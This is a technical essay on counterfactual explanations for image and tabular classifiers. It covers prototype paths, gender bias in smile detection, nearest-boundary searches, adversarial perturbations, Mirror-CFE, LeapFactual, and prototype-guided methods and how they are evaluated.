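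As supporting evidence, they report that the classifier was right for 89.9% of men and 91.1% of women. But the standard deviation was 1.37 points for men, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap, and 0.33 for women. Four training runs with that much variation can't establish such a small gap. Each trained model classifies both men and women, so it would help to know the gap within each run, but the paper gives only the averages.

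Overall accuracy is a weak test of bias because opposite errors can cancel out. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary neural network to detect smiles in CelebA and found a similar gap, with 90.0% accuracy for women and 88.4% for men. The error rates differed much more: the network wrongly detected a smile on 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men, and it missed 5.0% of women's smiles and 11.2% of men's. A classifier that used a female appearance as evidence of a smile would produce this pattern of errors.

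*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) therefore compares men and women separately for smiling and for unsmiling faces. It also warns that counterfactual images can overstate a bias, because the explanation method may change a person's gender more often than the classifier's behaviour warrants. Haselhoff and colleagues don't separate smiling from unsmiling faces in their figures, so those figures could hide a larger bias.

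### Data, classifier or passenger

The prototypes could look female because most of the photographs show women. The classifier could also be using a female appearance as evidence of a smile. Or gender could have no effect on the score, and the prototype path would change it anyway, like hair colour in the earlier example.

The CelebA data are imbalanced by gender. The smiling and unsmiling classes are about the same size, since *SwordBench* (2026) lists 48% of the training images as smiling. But women appear in 65% of the smiling images, according to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019). The error rates in Denton and colleagues' results imply that women made up about 69% of the smiling faces and 54% of the unsmiling ones in their test images.

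Smiling also tends to occur with other features that people associate with women. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, grouped the labels by how they occur together and found "smiling" in the same group as heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings and no beard. The group is loose, though. In CelebA-HQ, a smaller, high-resolution version of the collection, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between the smiling and gender labels.

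A rough calculation shows what a GdVAE might do with such data. Suppose one latent coordinate recorded only gender, as +1 for women and −1 for men. With the shares from the test images, its mean would be 0.38 among smiling faces and 0.08 among unsmiling ones, and its variance within each class would be about 0.93. Dividing the difference between the means by the variance gives a weight of about 0.32. A woman would then score 0.65 higher for "smiling" than a man with the same expression, enough to raise a predicted probability of smiling from 50% to 66%. The classifier would be using gender, though a clear smile should easily outweigh it.

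An unsmiling man has a gender coordinate of −1. The full path to the smiling prototype moves him to 0.38, or 69% of the way from the male value to the female one. He would look much more female, although this change in his gender coordinate would add only about 0.45 to his score. The Mahalanobis nearest-boundary path runs parallel to the line between the prototypes. Even if it were as long as that line, it would move him only to −0.7, or 15% of the way, which would be hard to see.

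In this example, an imbalance in the data leads the classifier to use gender slightly, and the prototype path makes the effect look large. The classifier would produce strikingly female prototypes but nearest-boundary images with no visible change of gender, which fits what Haselhoff and colleagues observed. The effect of gender on the decision depends on how much the two prototypes differ in gender, however female they both look.

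In the real model, gender is probably spread over many coordinates, and the training that separates the classes can move the prototypes away from the plain averages. The decoder receives the class label along with the 64 latent numbers, so part of a decoded face may come from the label rather than the prototype. A single prototype for all smiling people will also tend to look like the majority of them.

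### Changing gender while keeping the smile

One could test whether the classifier uses gender by changing features linked to gender while keeping the expression the same. If the score doesn't change, the female look of the prototypes doesn't affect the decision. If it does change, one could retrain the model on a sample in which men and women smile equally often. If the effect then disappeared, the imbalance in the labels caused it. The prototypes might still look female, because women would still be the majority in both classes. Haselhoff and colleagues don't report either test.

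Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that photographs gathered from the world can show only correlations, so learning what affects an algorithm requires experiments that change one attribute at a time. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) reports that, for gender classifiers, the usual comparison of error rates suggested biases by gender and skin colour, while experiments with matched synthetic faces suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

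Denton and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their smile detector. They trained an image generator on CelebA and found directions in its latent space that changed features such as makeup, beards and apparent age. They used equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces to find these directions, so that the smile would not change too, and they also balanced the gender labels. The detector's label for some faces switched between "smiling" and "not smiling" even though the mouth looked nearly the same. The scores changed most for faces that started near the boundary. They chose not to alter gender itself, partly because this would only have changed a set of stereotyped features.

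Their experiment also shows how hard it is to change one feature alone. Adding makeup sometimes changed the hair or removed a beard, so we can't be certain that makeup caused a change in the score. Denton and colleagues judged by eye whether the smile had stayed the same, and left a larger test with human raters to future work.

A generator that imitates the data more faithfully can make this problem worse. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that tends not to add beards to women, because CelebA has few examples of bearded women. When it changes a woman's face to a man's, it also removes the makeup. Such images are more realistic but less useful for finding which feature the classifier responds to.

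In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried retraining, but for hair rather than smiles. They varied the correlation between the hair labels and the "male" label in the training data, then compared the image regions the classifier relied on for hair with those it relied on for gender. As the correlation weakened, the regions overlapped less for wavy hair, but the overlap didn't change for blond hair. They suspect an unlabelled feature is responsible for the blond hair result. Balancing the labels may therefore fail to remove a bias, and a smile detector could have the same problem.

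Later tests on smiles used biases that the researchers created on purpose. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) strengthened the link between women and smiling in the training data, and its measure of bias was highest for smiling women and lowest for smiling men. *BiasEdit* (2026) tied smiling to both women and youth, and its detection method correctly identified both. These tests show that a method can find a strong bias, but not whether the weaker link in the original CelebA data affects the GdVAE's decisions, and none of them tested the GdVAE.

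## The nearest boundary in ordinary deep networks

The GdVAE has an exact formula for the nearest boundary point because Haselhoff and colleagues gave it a flat boundary. An ordinary deep network has a curved boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions, and no formula gives the nearest point on it, so a program has to search for that point.

### The search

Wachter and colleagues described the search that many later methods build on. Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs match known answers. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, solving

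min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the network's output for x′, and y′ the output the user wants. The squared term penalises the difference between f(x′) and y′, and d penalises the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second.

The program starts from a random x′ and moves it in small steps that lower the total. When x′ settles, the program raises λ and continues until the output is close enough to y′. A search near a curved boundary can stop at a point that isn't the nearest overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starts and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

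The two-coordinate example from the GdVAE shows the effect of raising λ. The input (4, 1) has a score of 6, the target is 0, and d is the squared Euclidean distance. The search settles at a score of 1 with λ = 1, 0.12 with λ = 10, and 0.01 with λ = 100. The points approach the exact answer, (2.8, −1.4), but stay on the original side of the boundary. A search with the boundary itself as its target can therefore return an input that hasn't changed class, so it is safer to set the target slightly beyond the boundary.

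Wachter and colleagues show how much a counterfactual depends on the distance d, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, college grade average and entrance exam score. They look for the smallest change that would bring each prediction to the average. One white student has a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Under squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual barely changes either number but gives the student a race of 0.9, on a scale where 0 means white and 1 means Black. If race can only be 0 or 1, the counterfactual instead has a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so when both are measured in raw units, even an absurd change to the grade average adds little to the distance.

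Their preferred distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and adds up the results without squaring them. With this distance, the explanation changes only the exam score, to 32.4. Leaving out the square keeps the list of changes short, because squaring penalizes one big change more than several small ones with the same total, so the search tends to spread the change over all the features.

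### Why the nearest flip can be invisible

Searching for the nearest counterfactual works well for a table with three columns, where it gives a short list of changes, but on a photograph it tends to find an invisible adversarial perturbation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) examines why people accept counterfactuals as explanations but not adversarial perturbations, even though the two searches are formally equivalent. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive limits on the distance between their results.

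Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, discuss two reasons why such small changes can flip a decision. The first is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the score were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 in the direction that lowers the score would lower it as much as changing 590 values by the full range. Nobody would notice the one-level change in the picture. The second reason is depth. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and the stretches multiply. A difference that grew by half in each of 19 layers would be about 2,200 times larger at the output.

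If a change too small to see flips the classifier's decision, the changed image is still a true counterfactual, and it is useful to know that the decision changes so easily. But a person who compares the original and changed images learns nothing about which features mattered.

*Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (2021) replies that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples because they stay within the data distribution and people can see the change. The designer adds these requirements, which don't follow from how the classifier decides. Someone who searches only among realistic images won't find out that faint noise would have flipped the decision too. The restriction also introduces a second model, of what images look like, and its biases can affect the counterfactual, as with the generator that tended not to add beards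 to women.

### Measuring distance inside the network

Elliott and colleagues wanted to avoid a generator, since at the time none could model varied photographs well enough. They changed the distance instead. Let M(x′) be the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so that M is negative once the decision has changed. They minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

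where C_l(x) is the output of the network's layer l and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. They set T to −2, so the search aims well past the boundary. The middle term makes it expensive to exploit a tiny pixel change that grows from layer to layer, because the growth shows up in the layers along the way.

With this term, the changes are concentrated on the object, with few in the background. To measure this, Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the most-changed region in each of 2,000 photographs and counted a miss when it overlapped too little with the object's true box. The method missed in 43% of the photographs, compared with 46% without the extra term. A variant that also used the classifier's gradient missed in 41%. Ten existing methods for highlighting important regions missed in 44% to 52%. The improvement is small, and the researchers had used the first 1,000 images to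 choose which layers to include.

The altered photographs also look the same as the originals, so the explanation has to be a heat map of where the pixels changed. The map can show that the classifier relied on the butterfly and not the flowers, but not how the butterfly would have to differ.

### Crossing the boundary in the last layer

The last layer of a typical image classifier is linear, even though the layers before it aren't. It computes one weighted sum of its input features for each class. In the space of those features, the boundary between two classes is flat, so a version of the GdVAE's formula applies.

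Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use this fact in a method called Mirror-CFE. Let z be the features of an image, w the weights of the desired class minus those of the original class, and b the corresponding difference between the two constants. The boundary is the set of points where w·z + b = 0. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as a mirror and move the features straight across:

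z_k = z − 2k(w·z + b)w/‖w‖².

At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the reflected point, which is the same distance from the boundary on the other side. (The printed formula divides by the length of w only once, so it gives these positions only if w has length 1.) With two classes, the reflection swaps their probabilities, so an image classified as a 4 with 95% confidence becomes a 9 with 95% confidence. With more classes, the program has to adjust the reflected point numerically.

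The reflected point depends on the original point and the boundary but not on where the members of the new class lie, so it can receive a confident score even when it is very untypical of that class. In the two-coordinate example, the reflection of (4, 1) is (1.6, −3.8). Only about 0.4% of the opposing class lies further from the class prototype than this point, compared with 5% for the boundary point.

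Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder to turn features into pictures, using the unchanged classifier as the encoder. Training rewards images that look real and that the classifier maps back to the intended features and probabilities. At first they also rewarded similarity to the original pixels, but the decoder learned to add invisible noise, which produced adversarial examples again. They replaced this reward with a rule that relative distances between pictures should match those between their features. If the altered features are twice as far from those of a real image of the new class as from those of the original, the altered picture should also be twice as far in pixels from that real image as from the original, within a tolerance of 20%.

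This design worked for small pictures of digits and clothes, but larger pictures came out blurred because the last layer's features had lost the fine detail. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore let the decoder take detail from the classifier's earlier layers. They edit this detail only in regions that contribute strongly to the score of either class, and the editable area grows with k. The resulting picture thus depends partly on where the designers chose to allow changes.

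The method was tested on images of digits, clothes, blood cells under a microscope, and celebrity faces with closed or slightly open mouths. The table compares the first image past the boundary with the image at the reflected point. The FID values are comparable only within a dataset. The last column gives validity after blurring, which should remove fine adversarial noise.

| | Pixel difference | FID | Validity | Validity after blurring |
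|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first flip | 0.16 | 3.25 | 100% | 99% |
| Digits, reflected point | 0.26 | 3.20 | 100% | 99% |
| Clothes, first flip | 0.12 | 2.80 | 99% | 99% |
| Clothes, reflected point | 0.25 | 4.40 | 99% | 96% |
| Blood cells, first flip | 0.05 | 86.0 | 99% | 99% |
| Blood cells, reflected point | 0.14 | 132.9 | 99% | 98% |
| Faces, first flip | 0.08 | 8.78 | 94% | 87% |
| Faces, reflected point | 0.08 | 8.97 | 94% | 89% |

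C3LT, the rival method from the GdVAE tests, changed the class of every digit and face, but only 79% of the digits and 81% of the faces kept the new class after blurring. By this measure, Mirror-CFE rarely relies on fine noise.

When the researchers inspected the pictures themselves, they judged the first flip to be adversarial for the blood cells and for two of the three pairs of clothes, even though 99% of these images survived the blur. In these cases the changes became visible only further on, toward the reflected point. PGD, a standard attack, also scored 99% after blurring on the blood cells, so a change can evidently survive a blur even when people can't make it out. The nearest flip therefore wasn't always a usable explanation, even with the classifier's own features and a trained decoder.

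The steps along the path can suggest what the classifier relies on. In one case it mistook a checked coat for a shirt, and the checks faded as the image moved toward "coat". Many shirts in that dataset have checks, so the classifier may well use them to recognize shirts. As with the female-looking smile prototypes, though, the checks might have faded only because they are less common on coats in the data.

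### When the gradient gives out

Mirror-CFE can calculate its path because it works in the last layer. Searches that start from the pixels, or from the latent space of a separate generator, usually have to follow a gradient. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong.

The gradient can become too weak to follow, especially when the route is long and passes through the regions of other classes. For example, the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, has a slope of 0.25 at the boundary but only about 0.0025 at a score of 6. A search based on that probability therefore has the smallest gradient to follow when it starts from a confidently classified image, which is also when it has the furthest to go.

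A search that reaches the boundary can still fail, because it stops just past the classifier's boundary, which may not be where the classes really divide. The classifier may label an altered 8 as a 6 even though the image lacks the key features of a 6. Cao and colleagues call such results uninformative and potentially misleading. They are right if the user wants to know what a 6 looks like, but an 8 classified as a 6 is valuable to someone checking the classifier.

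Cao and colleagues replace the gradient search with flow matching, a way of training a network to carry points from one distribution to another. They pair each image's latent point with a random noise point and record the class the classifier gives the image. The network receives a point on the line between the two, together with the class, and learns to predict the direction and speed of travel from noise to image. Following its predictions forward turns noise into an image of the chosen class, while following them backward removes the class information and, ideally, keeps everything else, such as the handwriting.

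To turn an 8 into a 6, the program runs backward with the label 8, then forward with the label 6. A full run in both directions replaces the class completely. Cao and colleagues call the result "global" because an 8 and a 3 in the same handwriting would become the same 6. Digits in different handwriting stay different, unlike on a prototype path. For a "local" counterfactual, the program repeats short runs backward and forward, checks the label after each pair, and stops when the label changes. An optional last stage makes the forward runs slightly longer than the backward ones, which pushes the image deeper into the new class.

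The method needs only the classifier's labels, so a person could serve as the classifier. Cao and colleagues simulated such a person with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, which they used to distinguish smiling faces from other faces. Ten short trips produced the desired label for 96% of 1,024 faces, and twenty for 99%.

On handwritten digits, a gradient search reached the desired class in 83% of cases and LeapFactual in 99%. The gradient search changed stroke thickness by 17% on average, compared with 8% for LeapFactual. Both methods used the same encoder and decoder, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

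Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the last stage on galaxy photographs. They trained a classifier on 20% of the training photographs, generated counterfactuals from it, and added them to its training data as if their new labels were correct. Counterfactuals that stopped at the flip lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while those that went through the last stage raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the real photographs gave 85.3%. The images at the flip carried the weak classifier's mistakes into the new training data. The images further on fitted their labels better, which made them better examples of galaxies but less informative about where that classifier goes wrong.

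### What a nearest counterfactual proves

LeapFactual finds the first class change along its route, but a closer one may exist elsewhere. A gradient search that gets stuck can also miss a closer one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call any altered input with a different class a weak counterfactual. A strong counterfactual is one for which no closer input changes the decision.

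A strong counterfactual therefore proves that every input closer to the original has the original's class. If the distance is a sum over the features, every change in the counterfactual is also necessary, because undoing any one of them produces an input closer to the original, which must have the original's class. A weak counterfactual may include unnecessary changes, but anyone who can run the classifier can check for them by undoing the changes one at a time.

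This reasoning supports what Wachter and colleagues infer about race from their law school data. Some counterfactuals changed a Black student's race to white, which they take as evidence that the prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race. Under their preferred distance, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network scored both groups. A nearest counterfactual shows one set of features that matters and may leave out others.

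Günther and colleagues ask what each kind of counterfactual reveals about other inputs. Many classifiers could have produced a given prediction, and a counterfactual rules some of them out. They call the counterfactual informative if the remaining classifiers are, as a group, less able to fit random labels, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

A weak counterfactual isn't informative if the classifier could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth, because some such classifier fits the counterfactual together with any labels for the other inputs. A strong counterfactual is still informative because it fixes the class of a whole region around the original.

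A weak counterfactual becomes informative if we know that the classifier is simple. A limit on the depth of a decision tree is enough. A limit on how fast the score can change is also enough if the user learns the counterfactual's score. If that score is −0.6 and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input within 0.3 of the counterfactual has the same class.

Any reduction in complexity counts as "informative" here, and Günther and colleagues leave the amount of information to future work. For photographs, the amount may be tiny. If the smallest pixel change that flips the classification is invisible, the region that a strong counterfactual guarantees contains only versions of the same photograph that nobody could tell apart. The guarantee holds, but we learn almost nothing from it about other photographs.

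Günther and colleagues also note that practical algorithms for finding counterfactuals never guarantee a strong one. Flat boundaries are an exception. With two classes, the GdVAE's nearest-boundary formula and the point where Mirror-CFE meets its mirror both give true minima. But these are minima in feature space, not in the decoded picture, so another picture with fewer changed pixels might also flip the decision.

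### Equal accuracy, different counterfactuals

Even a strong counterfactual describes only one trained model, and an equally accurate model may have its boundary elsewhere. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*. Each classifier was a frozen pretrained encoder with a linear layer trained on its output. For each input, they used gradient search in the encoder's feature space to try to reach the runner-up class within a fixed radius and number of steps.

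On handwritten digits, two encoders differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the success rate of the search. On chest X-rays, a similar difference in accuracy came with a 27-point gap in success rate. Differences in feature scale may explain part of these gaps. The radius was the same for every encoder on a given dataset, so it would cover less of the space of an encoder whose features spread over a wider range.

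Gemou and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear layer from different random starting weights. For film reviews encoded by the language model BERT, the success rate varied by 33 points while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. For one pair of encoders for film posters and plot summaries, the success rate varied by 59 points while accuracy varied by 2. For one encoder on the chest X-rays, the success rate varied by only 6 points. Where the variation is large, retraining can change which inputs appear to be close to another decision, even though the model is no better or worse at its task.

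The paper explains the differences in search success with two quantities. Boundary distance is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, divided by how steeply that gap changes with the input. Local support measures how near the input is to examples of the target class, using the distance to the 20th nearest one. Searches succeeded less often when the boundary was further away. Boundary distance predicted success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further.

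The contribution of local support is odd because the classifiers were linear. For a linear classifier, the distance to each boundary can be computed exactly, and these distances alone determine whether a flip exists within the radius. The search method may explain the contribution. Its steps are designed to raise the target class's score but not to lower the original class's score, so they don't generally follow the shortest route to the boundary. Local support might help predict when the search will fail to find a flip by this longer route.

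Local support is more clearly useful for judging where a search ends. If the decision changes at a point far from every real member of the new class, the result is the feature-space equivalent of an unrealistic image. In one example, a search that started from an 8 failed to reach the class "3" and ended 11.3 units from the nearest 3s. Gemou and colleagues then rescaled the search's steps and radius and added a term that pulled it toward nearby 3s. The new search changed the decision and ended 6.1 units from the nearest 3s.

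### What boundary points give away

A counterfactual on the boundary can reveal much more about a model than an ordinary prediction does. For a linear classifier and the Euclidean distance, a single strong counterfactual is enough to reconstruct the whole boundary. In the two-coordinate example, the nearest boundary point to (4, 1) is (2.8, −1.4). The boundary must pass through that point at right angles to the step from (4, 1), which gives the line z₁ + 2z₂ = 0. Anyone who knows this line can work out the classifier's decision on every other input. Reconstructing a curved boundary takes many such points.

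Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, copied classifiers using their answers and counterfactuals, without assuming a flat boundary. They treated each counterfactual as belonging half to each class. With 300 to 500 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 93% to 97% of test cases across four datasets, including credit and income data. The originals were logistic regressions, which have flat boundaries, so deep networks would probably be harder to copy.

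The type of counterfactual also mattered. On the income data, 500 queries gave 96% agreement when the counterfactuals were the smallest changes, but 83% when they came from a generator meant to keep them realistic. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the generator, since such models often do poorly on tabular data. A company that offers counterfactual explanations may therefore help a competitor copy its model. Applicants could also benefit, because a copy would let them estimate their chances before making a formal application that might affect their credit score.

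## Digits and tumour data: adding a pull toward the class prototype

In an ordinary network, the search for the smallest change often ends at an image that has the new label but still looks like the old class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, kept this search and added a pull toward typical members of another class. In one of their examples, the search starts from a handwritten 5 and, without the pull, ends at an image that the classifier labels 3 but that still looks like a 5. Adding the pull makes the search change more of the image and produce a readable 6.

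Van Looveren and Klaise want the altered input to be realistic for its new class, not just for the data as a whole. For example, adding bedrooms alone might lift a model's valuation of a house above £500,000. The altered house may resemble many houses in the data, but not those worth more than £500,000, which also tend to have more floor space.

### What the search minimises

The method looks for the change δ to an input x₀ that minimises

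c·L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto.

L_pred is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class. In the experiments, it stopped falling once the two probabilities were equal, so moving further past the boundary did not reduce it. The weight c has the same role as λ in Wachter and colleagues' objective. The next two terms are the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of their squares. The program also sets very small changes to zero, which keeps the number of altered pixels down.

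L_AE penalises altered images that an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) rebuilds badly. This term discourages noise, but it doesn't penalise an image for belonging to the wrong class, because the autoencoder can rebuild a 5 labelled 3 as easily as any other 5. The search that produced the unreadable "3" already included L_AE.

The new term is

L_proto = θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − proto‖²,

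where ENC is the encoder and θ sets the strength of the pull. To find the prototype, the program labels a sample of training images with the classifier and encodes them. For each class other than the original one, it averages the encodings of the K images nearest to x₀ in latent space. The nearest of these averages becomes the prototype. K was 5 in the main experiment on digits.

Without an encoder, the program works with the original features and stores each class in a k-d tree, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly. The prototype is then a real example, the k-th nearest member of another class.

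Among the steps at which the decision has flipped, the program returns the one with the smallest change. The search doesn't have to reach the prototype.

### Between the nearest boundary and the prototype

The two-coordinate example from the GdVAE shows how the pull combines with the search for a small change. The input is (4, 1), the prototype is (−2, −1), and the boundary is the line z₁ + 2z₂ = 0. To keep the calculation simple, let the two coordinates be the input itself, leave out L_AE and the absolute changes, and make c large enough to force a flip. The best point then depends on θ:

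| θ | Best point |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2.8, −1.4) |
| 0.25 | (2.0, −1.0) |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.4) |
| 1.5 | (0.4, −0.2) |

With no pull, the counterfactual is the nearest boundary point. As the pull grows, the counterfactual moves along the boundary until it reaches the point where the prototype path crosses it. A stronger pull moves the counterfactual past the boundary along that path.

The prototype also changes with the input, because it averages only the K nearest members of the other class. Two differently written 7s may therefore be pulled toward different 9s, and their altered versions need not look the same. According to Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, the documentation for the method's software, a smaller K typically gives results that look more like the original and less like an average member of the new class. All inputs share one prototype, as in the GdVAE, only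 when K covers the whole class.

Van Looveren and Klaise formed the prototype by averaging the K nearest members of the class, with K set to 2, 5, 20 or the whole class. By their measures, realism improved at first as K rose, but worsened when a single prototype averaged the whole class. They explain that the nearest few members lie close to the boundary and so aren't typical, while the whole class includes members that resemble other digits. The nearly empty centre of a class, which hurt the GdVAE's prototype images, may also contribute to the worse result for the whole class.

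### Two measures built from autoencoders

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two measures of realism, IM1 and IM2. Both need extra autoencoders, each trained on a single class. For an altered image x′,

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁.

IM1 is the new class's autoencoder's error in rebuilding the altered image, divided by the old class's autoencoder's error. A value below 1 means that the new class's autoencoder does better. IM2 compares the new class's rebuilt image with one from an autoencoder trained on all classes. If the two are similar, IM2 is low, and the altered image presumably looks normal for its class. The unreadable "3" had an IM1 of 1.81, against 1.04 for the readable 6, and the autoencoder trained on all classes rebuilt the "3" as a clear 5.

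In the digit test, the researchers took 50 images of each numeral and ran every search from three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each version of the loss. The table also includes their results for breast tumours.

| | Seconds | Steps | IM1 | IM2 (×10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain loss | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Digits, with autoencoder term | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
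| Digits, with prototype term | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Digits, with both terms | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Digits, prototype term but no prediction term | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Tumours, plain loss | 2.68 | 2,752 | 2.07 | 7.65 |
| Tumours, with prototype term | 0.35 | 253 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| Tumours, prototype term but no prediction term | 0.22 | 182 | 0.88 | 1.41 |

The prototype term cut the search time for digits by 77%. The plain search spent most of its time finding a workable value for c. If c is too small, the penalty on changes keeps the input in its original class, and if it is too large, the changes spread over many pixels. A pull toward another class makes the search less sensitive to the value of c.

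Realism improved too, although every average IM1 for digits stayed above 1. By this measure, even the digits with the best average still resembled their old class slightly more than their new one. But some digits are easier to rebuild than others, so 1 may not be the right dividing line.

### Whether the measures favour the method

Pulling a counterfactual toward the encodings of real 6s should produce an image that an autoencoder trained on 6s can reconstruct. IM1 therefore measures much the same property that the prototype term encourages, even though the two use different autoencoders.

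Van Looveren and Klaise also ran a statistical test that needs no autoencoder. It compared the altered digits with real digits of the same class, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. For classes with more than 200 samples, most of its rejections were of the two versions without the prototype term. They ran the test separately for each class because the plain search produces images similar to adversarial examples. Such images still resemble real digits of their original class, so they would pass a test that pooled all the classes.

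An outside comparison was much less favourable. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) trained a second classifier and checked how often it also gave the altered images their new label. A change that exploits one network's quirks should usually fail to change another network's prediction. On ordinary handwritten digits, the second classifier gave the new label to 73% of the images from a plain gradient search and only 38% of those from the prototype method. On celebrity faces altered to add or remove makeup, the figures were 83% and 33%.

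Hvilshøj and colleagues ran the prototype method with its default settings, and better settings might have improved its results. They had also developed ECINN, the third method in the comparison. But neither reservation explains the problem with IM1, which was 0.99 for both sets of digits even though their agreement differed by 35 percentage points. On the faces, ECINN had the highest agreement and, by a version of the FID, the most realistic images, but the worst IM1.

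An almost black image received a better IM2 score than a readable 8, presumably because there was so little in it to reconstruct. The score also depends on the scale used for pixel values. When Hvilshøj and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5, and trained new autoencoders to match, IM2 for the same images from the prototype method rose almost fourfold. IM2 scores therefore can't be compared between papers that use different scales.

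### Tumours and related measurements

The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe cell nuclei in images of 569 tumours. Each record gives the mean, error and worst value of ten attributes, such as radius and texture. Van Looveren and Klaise trained a small network on 550 records to classify tumours as malignant or benign, then explained its decisions on the other 19, with five runs for each. The prototypes came from k-d trees, so each was the record of a real tumour.

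The prototype term made the search nearly eight times as fast and lowered IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, although 19 tumours are a small sample. The search also changed more values, but it tended to change several values of the same attribute, whereas the plain search spread its fewer changes over relatively more attributes. Van Looveren and Klaise consider this sensible, because when the worst radius rises, the mean radius should usually rise too.

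This makes sense as a description of tumours, but changing the worst radius alone may be enough to flip the classifier's decision. A reader who sees both values rise can't tell which one flipped it, as with the hair and the mouth in the GdVAE example.

### A search that the classifier does not steer

The prototype also makes it possible to drop L_pred. This saves time when the program can only query the classifier, because it must then estimate the gradient of L_pred by nudging each pixel up and down, which takes 1,568 predictions per step for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Van Looveren and Klaise measured 54.64 seconds for 100 steps of this search. Without L_pred, 100 steps took 0.53 seconds, because the program needed only one prediction per step to check whether the label had changed. The version without L_pred also had the best IM1 on both datasets.

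But now the classifier influences the direction of the search only by labelling the sample from which the program builds the prototypes. Later, it determines which steps count as a flip. Suppose two classifiers give the same labels to the original image and every image in the sample, but one recognises a 9 by its loop and the other by a mark in the corner. From the same random seed, the program would produce exactly the same sequence of altered images for both. Their explanations could differ only in which image the program picks from that sequence.

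The result is still a valid counterfactual, but the picture mostly shows how the encoder represents the difference between an input and nearby members of another class.

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested methods on data for which the right explanation is known. In FakeMNIST, every handwritten digit has a random label, and a dot in the image's top-left corner indicates the label. An ideal explanation of a classifier that had learned this rule would move the dot and leave the digit unchanged. The plain search and the full prototype method both altered the digit. ECINN didn't, but it can explain only its own kind of classifier, so it wasn't tested on the same network as the other two.

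A trained network may respond to stray pixels in the digit even though the labels don't depend on them, in which case the plain search reveals a real weakness. The pull toward a prototype can alter the digit whether or not the network responds to the change. The prototype method still scored better on IM1, at 1.03 against 1.22 for the plain search, although the second classifier agreed with 56% of its labels, against 88% for the plain search.

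### Realistic for the data or for the classifier

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) raise the general objection that if a second model learns what realistic inputs look like, the explanation's realism may come from that model and not from the classifier. They propose measuring faithfulness by whether the altered input fits what the classifier itself has learned about the class.

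"Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals" examines what a classifier has learned by starting from random inputs and repeatedly nudging them, with some added noise, toward a higher score for the desired class. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the counterfactual and the resulting samples. Implausibility is its average distance from real members of the class. The paper doesn't test Van Looveren and Klaise's method, but it does test REVISE, a related method that searches in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The paper's proposed method, ECCCo, uses no second model by default and favours inputs that the classifier scores highly with little uncertainty.

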